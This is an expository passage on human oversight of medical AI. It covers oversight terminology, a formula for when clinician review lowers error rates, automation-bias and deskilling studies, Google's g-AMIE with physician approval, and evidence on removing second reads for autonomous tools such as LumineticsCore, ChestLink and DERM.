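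*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common three-part version of human oversight. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in when something exceptional happens, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. Each has a typical weakness. People who approve decisions start rubber-stamping them when there are too many cases, people who monitor for long periods become less vigilant, and people who review only totals learn late about harm to an individual. The paper recommends combining the three according to what is at stake, with individual approval for the most consequential decisions or the most vulnerable people.

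These terms are useful shorthand, but "on the loop" has no settled meaning. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, follows a European Commission expert group in using it for people who monitor a system's overall operation. Poursoltan and colleagues use it for a tool that acts first, with staff reviewing selected actions afterwards. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) associates it with low-risk systems, while Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, recommend it for high-stakes imaging. A hospital that promises to keep a human on the loop might therefore mean that a doctor will review some of the day's cases, or that a manager will monitor the system's overall performance.

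Venugopal and colleagues, in *RadioGraphics*, use five categories: human in the loop, in a parallel loop, on the loop, over the loop and out of the loop. They place these on a spectrum from more verification work to more autonomy and risk. Five terms allow finer distinctions than three, and the spectrum reflects a real tradeoff, since checking more cases takes more work.

But a single spectrum combines how many individual outputs people check with how closely anyone watches overall performance. A concurrent reader whose accuracy nobody has measured since installation would sit at the "in" end, which seems the safest place. Autoverification would sit much nearer the "out" end, although a team monitors it every day and can stop it immediately. The four questions treat checking outputs and monitoring performance separately.

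The word "oversight" is similarly ambiguous. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, describes autonomous AI as operating "without direct human oversight", then calls for a rigorous monitoring programme and a simple way to switch the AI off. These positions are consistent only if "direct human oversight" means case review. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British paper from 2026, has the subtitle "can we take the human out of the loop?" but proposes that radiologists keep reading a random selection of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal.

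### First-degree and second-degree oversight

Laux, who works on AI regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, offers a distinction better suited to law, based on whether the human could have affected the initial decision. A doctor who weighs an AI's prediction before choosing a treatment is a first-degree overseer. An auditor who reads the system's logs a month later is a second-degree overseer, who can only correct what has already happened.

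This works well for a concurrent reader, where the radiologist has first-degree influence, and for the eye-screening camera, where the weekly grader has second-degree influence. It also helps with the unlogged triage tool. The radiologist determines the diagnosis but does not influence the order of the queue, so none of the hospital's doctors is a first-degree overseer of the tool's output.

Laux's two degrees of oversight do not correspond to case review and system review. A patient who asks a hospital to look again at an automated letter triggers second-degree oversight of a single case. An engineer who chooses the score below which a rule-out tool clears a scan influences the initial result for every future patient without reviewing any individual case. Laux suggests deciding case by case whether developers like this engineer count as overseers.

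The distinction may matter when a court decides who is liable for harm. It also affects whom a hospital should appoint. A first-degree overseer of a treatment tool needs to know medicine and how to work with the software, while an auditor may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education.

Laux wrote before the European Union settled the text of its AI Act, and left open whether the Act's article on human oversight would cover second-degree checks. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a 2026 case study of software that reads prostate scans, describes duties of both kinds, requiring qualified people to monitor performance and be able to intervene in individual outputs. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no specific requirement for human oversight. In the case study, a user who doubts the software's result should send the scan to a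 radiologist and record the reason. Whoever later reviews the tool's performance can then count these cases.

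## Continuous oversight, where a person checks every output

A clinician who checks every output can correct the tool's mistakes, but can also replace a correct result with a wrong one. Checking makes care safer only if the corrections outweigh the new mistakes, which is harder to achieve when the tool is accurate because there are fewer mistakes to correct.

### When a check lowers the error rate

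Suppose a tool's outputs are wrong at rate e. A reviewer catches a share c of the errors and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct outputs. The final error rate is made up of the errors the reviewer misses and the errors the reviewer adds:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer who catches half of them leaves 25 errors. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 28.5 errors on average. The final error rate is 5.35%, slightly higher than the 5% without review.

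Much depends on how good the tool was to begin with. The table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the tool.

| Tool's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses, per 1,000 | Errors the reviewer adds, per 1,000 | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 24 | 12.4% |
| 5% | 25 | 28.5 | 5.35% |
| 1% | 5 | 29.7 | 3.47% |

Review lowers the error rate only if ec > (1 − e)f, or equivalently, if e > f/(c + f). For this reviewer, the break-even value of e is about 5.7%. A useful check could therefore start to raise the error rate when the maker releases a more accurate version of the tool, even though the reviewer works as before.

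The formula counts every error equally, which is often wrong in medicine. Suppose a rule-out tool clears 10,000 mammograms, ten of which show cancer. A radiologist who looks at all of them finds five of the cancers and recalls 50 healthy women. The number of errors rises from 10 to 55, but a screening programme might well accept ten unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer found. If the reviewer instead dismissed correct cancer flags, even a few such mistakes could cancel out the benefit.

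The formula also assumes that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with the right answer. That is true of a yes-or-no question, but when there are several possible diagnoses, a doctor who rejects one wrong diagnosis may choose another. Also, c refers only to the cases the tool got wrong, which may be unusually hard. A radiologist who finds 90% of all cancers could find a much smaller share of those the software missed.

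### Wrong marks and missing marks

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, lowers c. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated this bias in mammography. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but was actually simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

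The share of correct answers after a wrong suggestion measures c, and the share of incorrect answers after a right suggestion measures f. Together, c and f give a break-even point for each group of readers.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Tool error rate above which review would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
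| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

These break-even points are probably too pessimistic for real screening. The experiment required the exact category, whereas a radiologist who chooses category 1 instead of 2 still considers the mammogram benign. The answers also had no effect on any patient's care. But the drop between the second and third columns is far too large to dismiss, and it was smaller, but still present, among more experienced readers. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that when the suggestion wrongly downgraded a finding, experts were as easily misled as trainees.

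A later experiment with real software found a similar weakness. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, the same 60 with marks from a program called Lunit. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women it wrongly flagged.

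The readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the software missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This is close to a direct measurement of c. Memory of the first session does not explain the fall, since it should, if anything, have helped the readers in the second. Their eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second when the software had failed to mark a cancer.

Readers did better with AI on its false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of the wrongly flagged women, compared with 21% without it. These must have been difficult mammograms, since readers recalled most of the women even without AI marks. Still, the experiment suggests that a missing mark is more dangerous than a wrong one, at least for experienced readers. A reader can examine a wrong mark and reject it, but has no reason to look again when a mark is missing.

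Inexperienced readers may be more easily misled by AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Each group had only 30 readings, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

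Marks also help when they are right. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced another eye-tracking study, in which AI improved the detection of breast cancer and helped radiologists give more attention to suspicious areas. The two results are consistent because marks draw the eye, which helps if the cancer is under the mark and hurts if it is somewhere else. A department worried about missed cancers could have radiologists read each mammogram before the marks appear, as with a second reader, though this would take more reading time. In the Taib experiment, the unaided readers found 71% of the cancers that the software had missed.

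### Advice from language models

A mark on a scan takes a few seconds to check. But a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, may give a fluent argument for its diagnosis, and checking that argument can take as much work as making the diagnosis. People defer to automation more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from bad AI advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

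Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Since only half of the cases contained planted errors, the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. If both groups did equally well on the untouched cases, physicians with flawed advice reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. They departed from correct advice about 9.5% of the time. By these rough estimates, their review would reduce errors only if the tool was wrong more than about 13% of the time. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so training may have helped, but it did not solve the problem.

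Doctors can also fail to benefit from a tool that is better than they are. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with ordinary reference material, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians consulted the model rather than approving its answers, so the trial does not measure f. But it shows that adding a doctor to an accurate system can produce a much worse result than the system alone, at least on written cases.

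Doctors can defer to other people in the same way. The same review cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A colleague who sees the first doctor's conclusion before checking it may therefore be no more independent than one who sees the software's.

### Vigilance when errors are rare

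The experiments so far contained far more errors than a good tool would make: 12 in 40 suggestions in Dratsch, 28 in 60 mammograms in Taib and 3 in 6 recommendations in Qazi. They are therefore much better evidence of whether clinicians can be misled than of how often it happens in a clinic.

Readers may catch a smaller share of the tool's errors (c) in practice than in experiments. A radiologist who has seen 200 correct results in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, whereas participants in an experiment see errors more often and might become suspicious. But participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are careless, so c could instead be higher in practice. Researchers have mostly avoided the question because it is expensive to answer. If a tool is wrong once in 100 cases, each reader has to work through about 5,000 cases to encounter 50 errors.

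Taib's readers also had little previous experience with AI, so the study could not show how years of reliable marks would affect them. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes an editorial by Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, who worries that even experienced radiologists who are used to good performance might overlook a change after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She suggests testing the tool regularly on separate local cases, which does not depend on anyone staying alert.

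The MASAI trial offers some reassurance about automation bias. It took place in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and sensitivity was higher with AI than without, so any automation bias was too small to cancel out the benefits. But overall sensitivity combines the cancers that the software marked with those it missed, so it does not measure how well readers detected each group.

### Do clinicians lose the skill they need for checking?

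Clinicians can catch a tool's misses only if they can find disease without its help. If they lose that ability through lack of practice, they will catch fewer of those misses over time, and the department will have no simple way to notice.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can draw a box around a suspected growth on the live video. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of patients examined without AI in the three months afterwards. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the decline remained after statistical adjustment, but the study was not randomised,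 and changes in the mix of patients could still explain it.

Another critic, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, proposes more specific explanations in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that clinicians with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Only 648 of the 1,382 later procedures were done without AI, so those patients may also have differed from the others.

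van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more sympathetic interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who can rely on the software to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They do not consider this harmful in itself, provided that hospitals preserve the skills they would need if the software failed. They recommend periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply published beside their letter, Budzyń and two colleagues described the original study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

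A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before the AI period and 27.2% afterwards, a difference well within what chance could produce. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after the AI was removed. This final rate did not differ significantly from the starting rate once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

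The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the effect would still matter for continuous oversight, because a clinician who checks the tool's output every day does not stop using it. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss of skill, and the doctors' skills could have changed for other reasons over the many months it lasted.

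### g-AMIE, where a doctor approves all advice

Continuous oversight usually means that a clinician checks the tool's answer to a question about a patient. Google has tested a design in which the AI also gathers information from the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice.

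The patient describes the problem by text. The chatbot asks about symptoms and history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to choose between them. Before each reply reaches the patient, another AI component checks it for a diagnosis or treatment recommendation and rewrites any reply that contains one. If the patient asks whether the problem could be cancer, for instance, the chatbot has to say that it cannot discuss specific possibilities.

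When the interview ends, the system writes a structured note with the patient's account, any findings, a proposed diagnosis and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads the note beside the full transcript, makes any needed edits, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician can do this hours later, which is why the researchers call it asynchronous oversight. By contrast, a doctor must rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, within 15 minutes.

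The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases with patient actors. They compared it with 20 early-career primary care physicians and with a group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Everyone followed the same rule against giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had produced them, and 19 independent physicians graded the results.

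| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

g-AMIE did better than both human groups on most measures, including the overall quality of the case after review. Reviewing its work took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

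The last row is the most relevant to oversight. The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The formula predicts this result when a reviewer checks work that is already good, although the graders rated quality on a scale rather than marking answers right or wrong. Vedadi and colleagues offer another possible explanation, regression to the mean, in which an unusually good first draft is likely to get worse after almost any change.

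But the grades probably undervalue the reviewers. Interviews and the edits themselves showed that the physicians consistently corrected details that the AI had invented or misstated. In one case, g-AMIE had overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Many other edits shortened the notes or added safety advice, which the grading did not measure well. The reviewers and graders may also have disagreed about good care. The graders thought that reviewers had edited the message inappropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases.

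The comparison with human clinicians is less useful than the table might suggest. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and doctors normally discuss a diagnosis during the consultation instead of withholding it. Actors with invented illnesses played the patients, and the text chat left out the physical examination.

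This design also limits what a reviewer can catch, because nearly everything the physician knows about the patient comes from the chatbot's interview. If the chatbot failed to ask about chest pain, the note and the transcript would both omit it, and the physician would have to notice the gap and arrange a follow-up. Some reviewers complained that the system gave them too few ways to contact the patient. A radiologist checking a mark on a scan has an easier task, because they can examine the whole scan.

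### Price's case against relying on the clinician

*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises the argument of W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, that regulators rely too heavily on clinicians to make AI safe. The FDA expects clinicians to review the basis of an AI recommendation and apply their own judgement. Hospitals are supposed to test tools locally, but many cannot afford the staff, so this work also falls to clinicians. Most clinicians lack the expertise or the time, and automation bias affects even those who have both.

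Price describes software that detected pneumonia on X-rays at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the hospital's surroundings rather than signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray would have had little chance of discovering this.

For now, he wants hospitals to give clinicians limited, well-defined checking tasks and to support them with training and monitoring. In the longer term, he wants the FDA to require tests of how AI performs with minimal clinical oversight, and he wants experts to audit random samples after sale. He thinks this would also help places with few doctors, where a tool that needs an expert to check it is of little use.

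*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* supports one reply, which is that clinicians know the patient's circumstances and tend to make different mistakes from software. This is a good reason to expect a high c for errors that can be explained by something like a recent operation.

Checking every output is a weaker safeguard when an error leaves no output to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a widely used American program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent evaluation found that 88% of its alerts were false and that it missed two-thirds of cases. Doctors could check and dismiss the false alerts, but they had no alert to check when the program missed a case.

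Another reply is that someone must be responsible for the patient, and a clinician can explain a decision and answer for it. g-AMIE's design depends on the physician who approves the message being accountable for it. But accountability alone does not make clinicians better at finding errors, and they can meet a formal oversight requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. Fear of blame could even discourage them from disagreeing with the AI. Allan Tucker of Brunel University, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests that agreeing with the AI may seem less risky than having to defend a decision to overrule it.

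The most promising reply is that better interfaces could raise c. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. However, they were partly relying on more AI to check the advice, and the light could be green for a mistake that all the models shared.

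Explanations of the AI's output have had mixed results. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. The format of the explanation may matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment with 101 American radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning helped most, while a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

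A simpler approach is to keep the clinician's judgement independent of the AI. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a design in which software compares the radiologist's report with the AI's findings and raises an alert only if they disagree. Because the radiologist reaches a conclusion before seeing any AI output, the absence of an AI mark cannot lead them to search less carefully, though an alert could still persuade them to abandon a correct answer.

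A hospital could estimate e, c and f for a particular tool to determine whether Price or his critics are right about it. A low count of overruled results is ambiguous, as it was for BoneXpert, so the hospital would need to compare a sample of both accepted and overruled outputs with a reference standard. If e were lower than f/(c + f), the hospital could review only a sample of cases, or keep checking every case but require a second opinion before anyone overturned a result.

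## Autonomous tools, where no person checks each case

If a clinician's review of a tool's output adds more errors than it removes, or costs more than it is worth, a hospital can make the tool autonomous by letting its output take effect without that review. People often say that such tools work with "no human oversight", which can mean at least three things.

### What "no human oversight" can mean

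Describing human oversight as "absent" usually means that no clinician reviews individual cases, so a patient may receive an all-clear based on an image that no clinician has looked at. It can also mean that the clinic leaves review of the tool's performance to the maker. A family practice with an eye-screening camera may be in this position because it employs nobody who can grade a retinal photograph. Taken literally, the term means that nobody in the clinic, the company or the regulator checks either single results or overall performance.

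The British company Skin Analytics makes DERM, which assesses photographs of suspicious moles and other skin lesions. The company's page *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes DERM as authorised to make clinical decisions "without oversight". The same page says that an independent body reviews the company's safety reports, so "oversight" here must mean review of individual cases.

Most autonomous products have some human oversight, even though no person reviews each case. Medical device law in the United States and Europe requires makers to handle complaints and report serious incidents, so a product that nobody reviews at all would be hard to sell legally. But a maker that only waits for complaints will learn little about missed disease, because patients who believe they are healthy have no reason to complain.

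### LumineticsCore for diabetic eye disease

LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It is for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the condition. Trained staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software analyses the photographs. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, or the photographs are too poor to analyse, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should have another test in 12 months, and no eye doctor looks at the negative result.

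In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the software on 900 people at ten American primary care sites. A specialist reading centre provided the reference standard from more detailed images. Among the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. Sensitivity was 87.2%, so the software missed about one affected person in eight, and specificity was 90.7%. The software could analyse the photographs of 96.1% of participants. The company that makes it funded the trial, and Abràmoff is the company's founder.

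The FDA authorised the product in April 2018 through the De Novo route, as a Class II (moderate-risk) device. Its rules for this type of device require the maker to train operators and to define in advance which technical changes could affect safety. They do not require clinics to have an expert grade a sample of negative results, so a clinic that wanted such an audit would have to arrange it. The programme that used ARDA in India did this every quarter.

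### ChestLink for normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, a rule-out tool from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues final reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads all the others.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists supplied the reference standard. The software classified 130 of the X-rays as normal, and 120 of them were. Of the other ten, nine had a less serious abnormality and one had a critical finding. The software's sensitivity was 99.1% for any abnormality and 99.8% for critical ones, compared with 72.3% and 93.5% for the hospitals' original reports.

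These sensitivities are less impressive than they look because ChestLink sent more than 91% of the X-rays to a radiologist, and a tool that refers nearly everything will miss very little. The original reports may also have deliberately omitted trivial abnormalities. Among these mostly ill patients, the software would have spared radiologists about one X-ray in twelve. It might clear a larger share in a clinic with healthier patients.

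ChestLink obtained European certification in 2022 as a Class IIb device, the second-highest risk class. Oxipit introduces the software in stages. The company first runs it on a hospital's old X-rays to estimate how many it could clear, then has people check its reports on new X-rays, and only then lets it report alone. European law requires the maker of a Class IIb device to update its safety report at least once a year. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that another rule-out tool, made by Vara, received European certification in September 2026 to report normal breast screens without a radiologist.

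### DERM and the shrinking second read

DERM, made by Skin Analytics, has the most detailed public record of how human review of individual cases can be withdrawn. It assesses adults whom a GP has urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph up to three lesions with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and the software labels each one with the most dangerous diagnosis that crosses its threshold. It therefore labels a lesion as melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer, if the lesion is probably harmless but might be melanoma.

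If DERM labels every lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with advice to watch for changes. In all other cases, a hospital dermatologist reviews the photographs. Dermatologists also assess lesions that DERM may not handle, such as those that are ulcerated, under a nail or on the palms and soles. These make up about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway, according to the *Committee discussion* by NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on new treatments and technology.

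At first, a dermatologist working with Skin Analytics also reviewed every case that DERM marked for discharge, within 48 hours, and could send the patient back to the hospital's dermatologists. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports the results from hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022, a period that covered two versions of the software. Skin Analytics funded the study and employed several of its authors.

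In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) later followed DERM's first three months at their own NHS hospital in north-west England, starting in November 2024.

| Site and version | DERM results given a second read | Sent back to a dermatologist | Cancers found among those sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, version A | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 11 |
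| West Suffolk, version A | 168 | 81 (48%) | 1 |
| Birmingham, version B | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 0 |
| West Suffolk, version B | 297 | 146 (49%) | 0 |
| North-west England | 311 | 80 (26%) | 4 |

With version B, second readers rejected 734 of 1,783 discharges and found no cancers. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the evidence was sufficient to remove the second read for low-risk lesions. They had suggested, as a general rule, that a tool should first meet its sensitivity target for at least six months at two or more sites.

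The result from north-west England is a reason for caution. One of the four cancers was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely do. Earnshaw and colleagues argue that removing human review may be premature. Four cancers are too few to give a precise rate, but the hospital's rate of about one in 78 is well above one in 600, which is about the highest true rate compatible with finding no cancers in 1,783 discharges. The difference may come from the patients, the photographs, the software version or the second readers. A hospital starting to use DERM could not know in advance which rate to expect.

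Hospitals withdrew the second read slowly. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (July 2024), written by the consultancy Edge Health, counted 19 organisations using DERM and described second reads of the discharges DERM proposed. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital leads the way with world-first autonomous AI technology* (March 2025) announced that the London hospital was discharging patients on DERM's result alone. Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI* gives a total discharge rate there of 54% (36% by DERM and 18% by dermatologists), compared with 49% for DERM with a second read and 37% for dermatologists working from photographs without AI. These are the company's figures and do not come from a controlled trial.

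NICE first proposed that the NHS wait for more research. After a panel upheld complaints about how the committee had applied its process, NICE recommended DERM in May 2025 for three years of use while the company gathers evidence. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". It does not set a minimum number of cases or an error rate to justify that confidence.

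Patients with black or brown skin should still have a second read throughout the three years. Skin Analytics estimates that they make up 2% to 4% of patients. DERM is certified in Europe as Class III, the highest risk class. In *Implementation considerations*, NICE also calls for regular monitoring of DERM's performance, and NHS England has promised an independent group to advise on data collection.

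Skin Analytics publishes post-market results for its tool, DERM. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, analysed lesions from 31 NHS pathways between December 2023 and November 2025. DERM assessed 116,419 lesions, of which 90,236 had a known outcome. The company's *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* lists the target for each cancer.

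| Cancer | Cases | Target sensitivity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1,889 | 95% | 96.9% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 95% | 98.1% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 90% | 97.9% |

DERM met all three targets, but with a sensitivity of 96.9%, it still missed about 59 melanomas in two years. It correctly cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of the benign lesions that had looked worrying enough to biopsy.

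All the authors work for Skin Analytics. A bigger limitation is that the analysis included only lesions that had a second read, because without one the company would often not have known whether a benign result was right. The figures are therefore good evidence of DERM's accuracy under supervision, but they leave out the patients whom hospitals sent home on DERM's result alone.

### The argument for dropping case review

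A hospital can justify not having a clinician check each case if four conditions hold. The tool is at least as accurate as the clinicians available. Its errors do limited harm. Clinicians reviewing its output would catch few of those errors, or would spend so much time on review that other patients would go without care. The tool refers low-confidence cases to a clinician.

How accurate a tool needs to be depends on what it replaces. For many patients with diabetes, the alternative to LumineticsCore is a referral to an eye clinic that they may never visit, so even a tool that misses one case in eight can be much better than no examination. The alternative to DERM is assessment by a dermatologist. In one study that NICE considered, DERM's sensitivity for cancer was 94.0%, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists working from photographs. In another, it was 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists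 who saw the patient in person. The NICE committee found no evidence that DERM missed more cancers than either group. But neither study tested whether the methods were equivalent, and the first study's results were too uncertain to rule out a real disadvantage for DERM.

In-person dermatologists were also much better at recognising harmless lesions. Their specificity was 77.4%, while DERM's was 45.0%.

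NHS England makes a stronger claim for DERM based on negative predictive value, the share of cleared lesions that are free of the disease. For melanoma, DERM scored 99.8% across 33,693 lesions, and dermatologists scored 98.9% in two published studies with a similar prevalence. Edge Health proposes 99% as a safety standard for such tools.

This standard is far too lenient. Only 2.5% of the lesions were melanomas, so a tool that cleared every patient would score 97.5%. If DERM's specificity stayed the same, it could miss nearly a third of all melanomas and still reach 99%. It did much better, failing to refer 40 of 835 melanomas, or about 5%. Sensitivity reflects this error rate directly, but a hospital that relied on the 99% standard might keep using a much worse tool.

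The accuracy of a tool may also be unknown for some of the people it serves. Thomas and colleagues had confirmed outcomes for 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types, and only two of these were cancers or very early cancers. DERM referred both, but two cases are too few to estimate its sensitivity. NICE therefore has good reason to keep the second read for these patients, even though it has seen no sign that DERM performs worse for them.

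The harm an error does depends on the disease and on what happens next. Diabetic retinopathy usually develops over years, and patients with a negative LumineticsCore result are due for another test in 12 months, which gives the clinic a second chance to find the disease if they return. But the same features might cause the software to miss it again, so the second test is not an independent check. Of the 40 melanomas that DERM did not refer, 25 were in situ or lentigo maligna, early forms that have not grown into the deeper skin. Most of the rest were more dangerous, and one was a nodular melanoma, which tends to grow fast.

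Patients may also judge the harm differently from experts. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face assessment and worried about using AI without a professional's review, because a missed skin cancer can be fatal.

The value of review is easiest to judge for DERM because the second read has a known price. NICE's *The technologies* lists it at £17 per case, on top of £30 for the AI assessment. At that price, second reads in north-west England cost about £1,300 for each cancer found, and second reads for version A cost about £2,200. Second reads for version B would have cost about £30,000 in total and found no cancers. These figures exclude the cost of further appointments for patients whom second readers sent back, most of whom did not have cancer.

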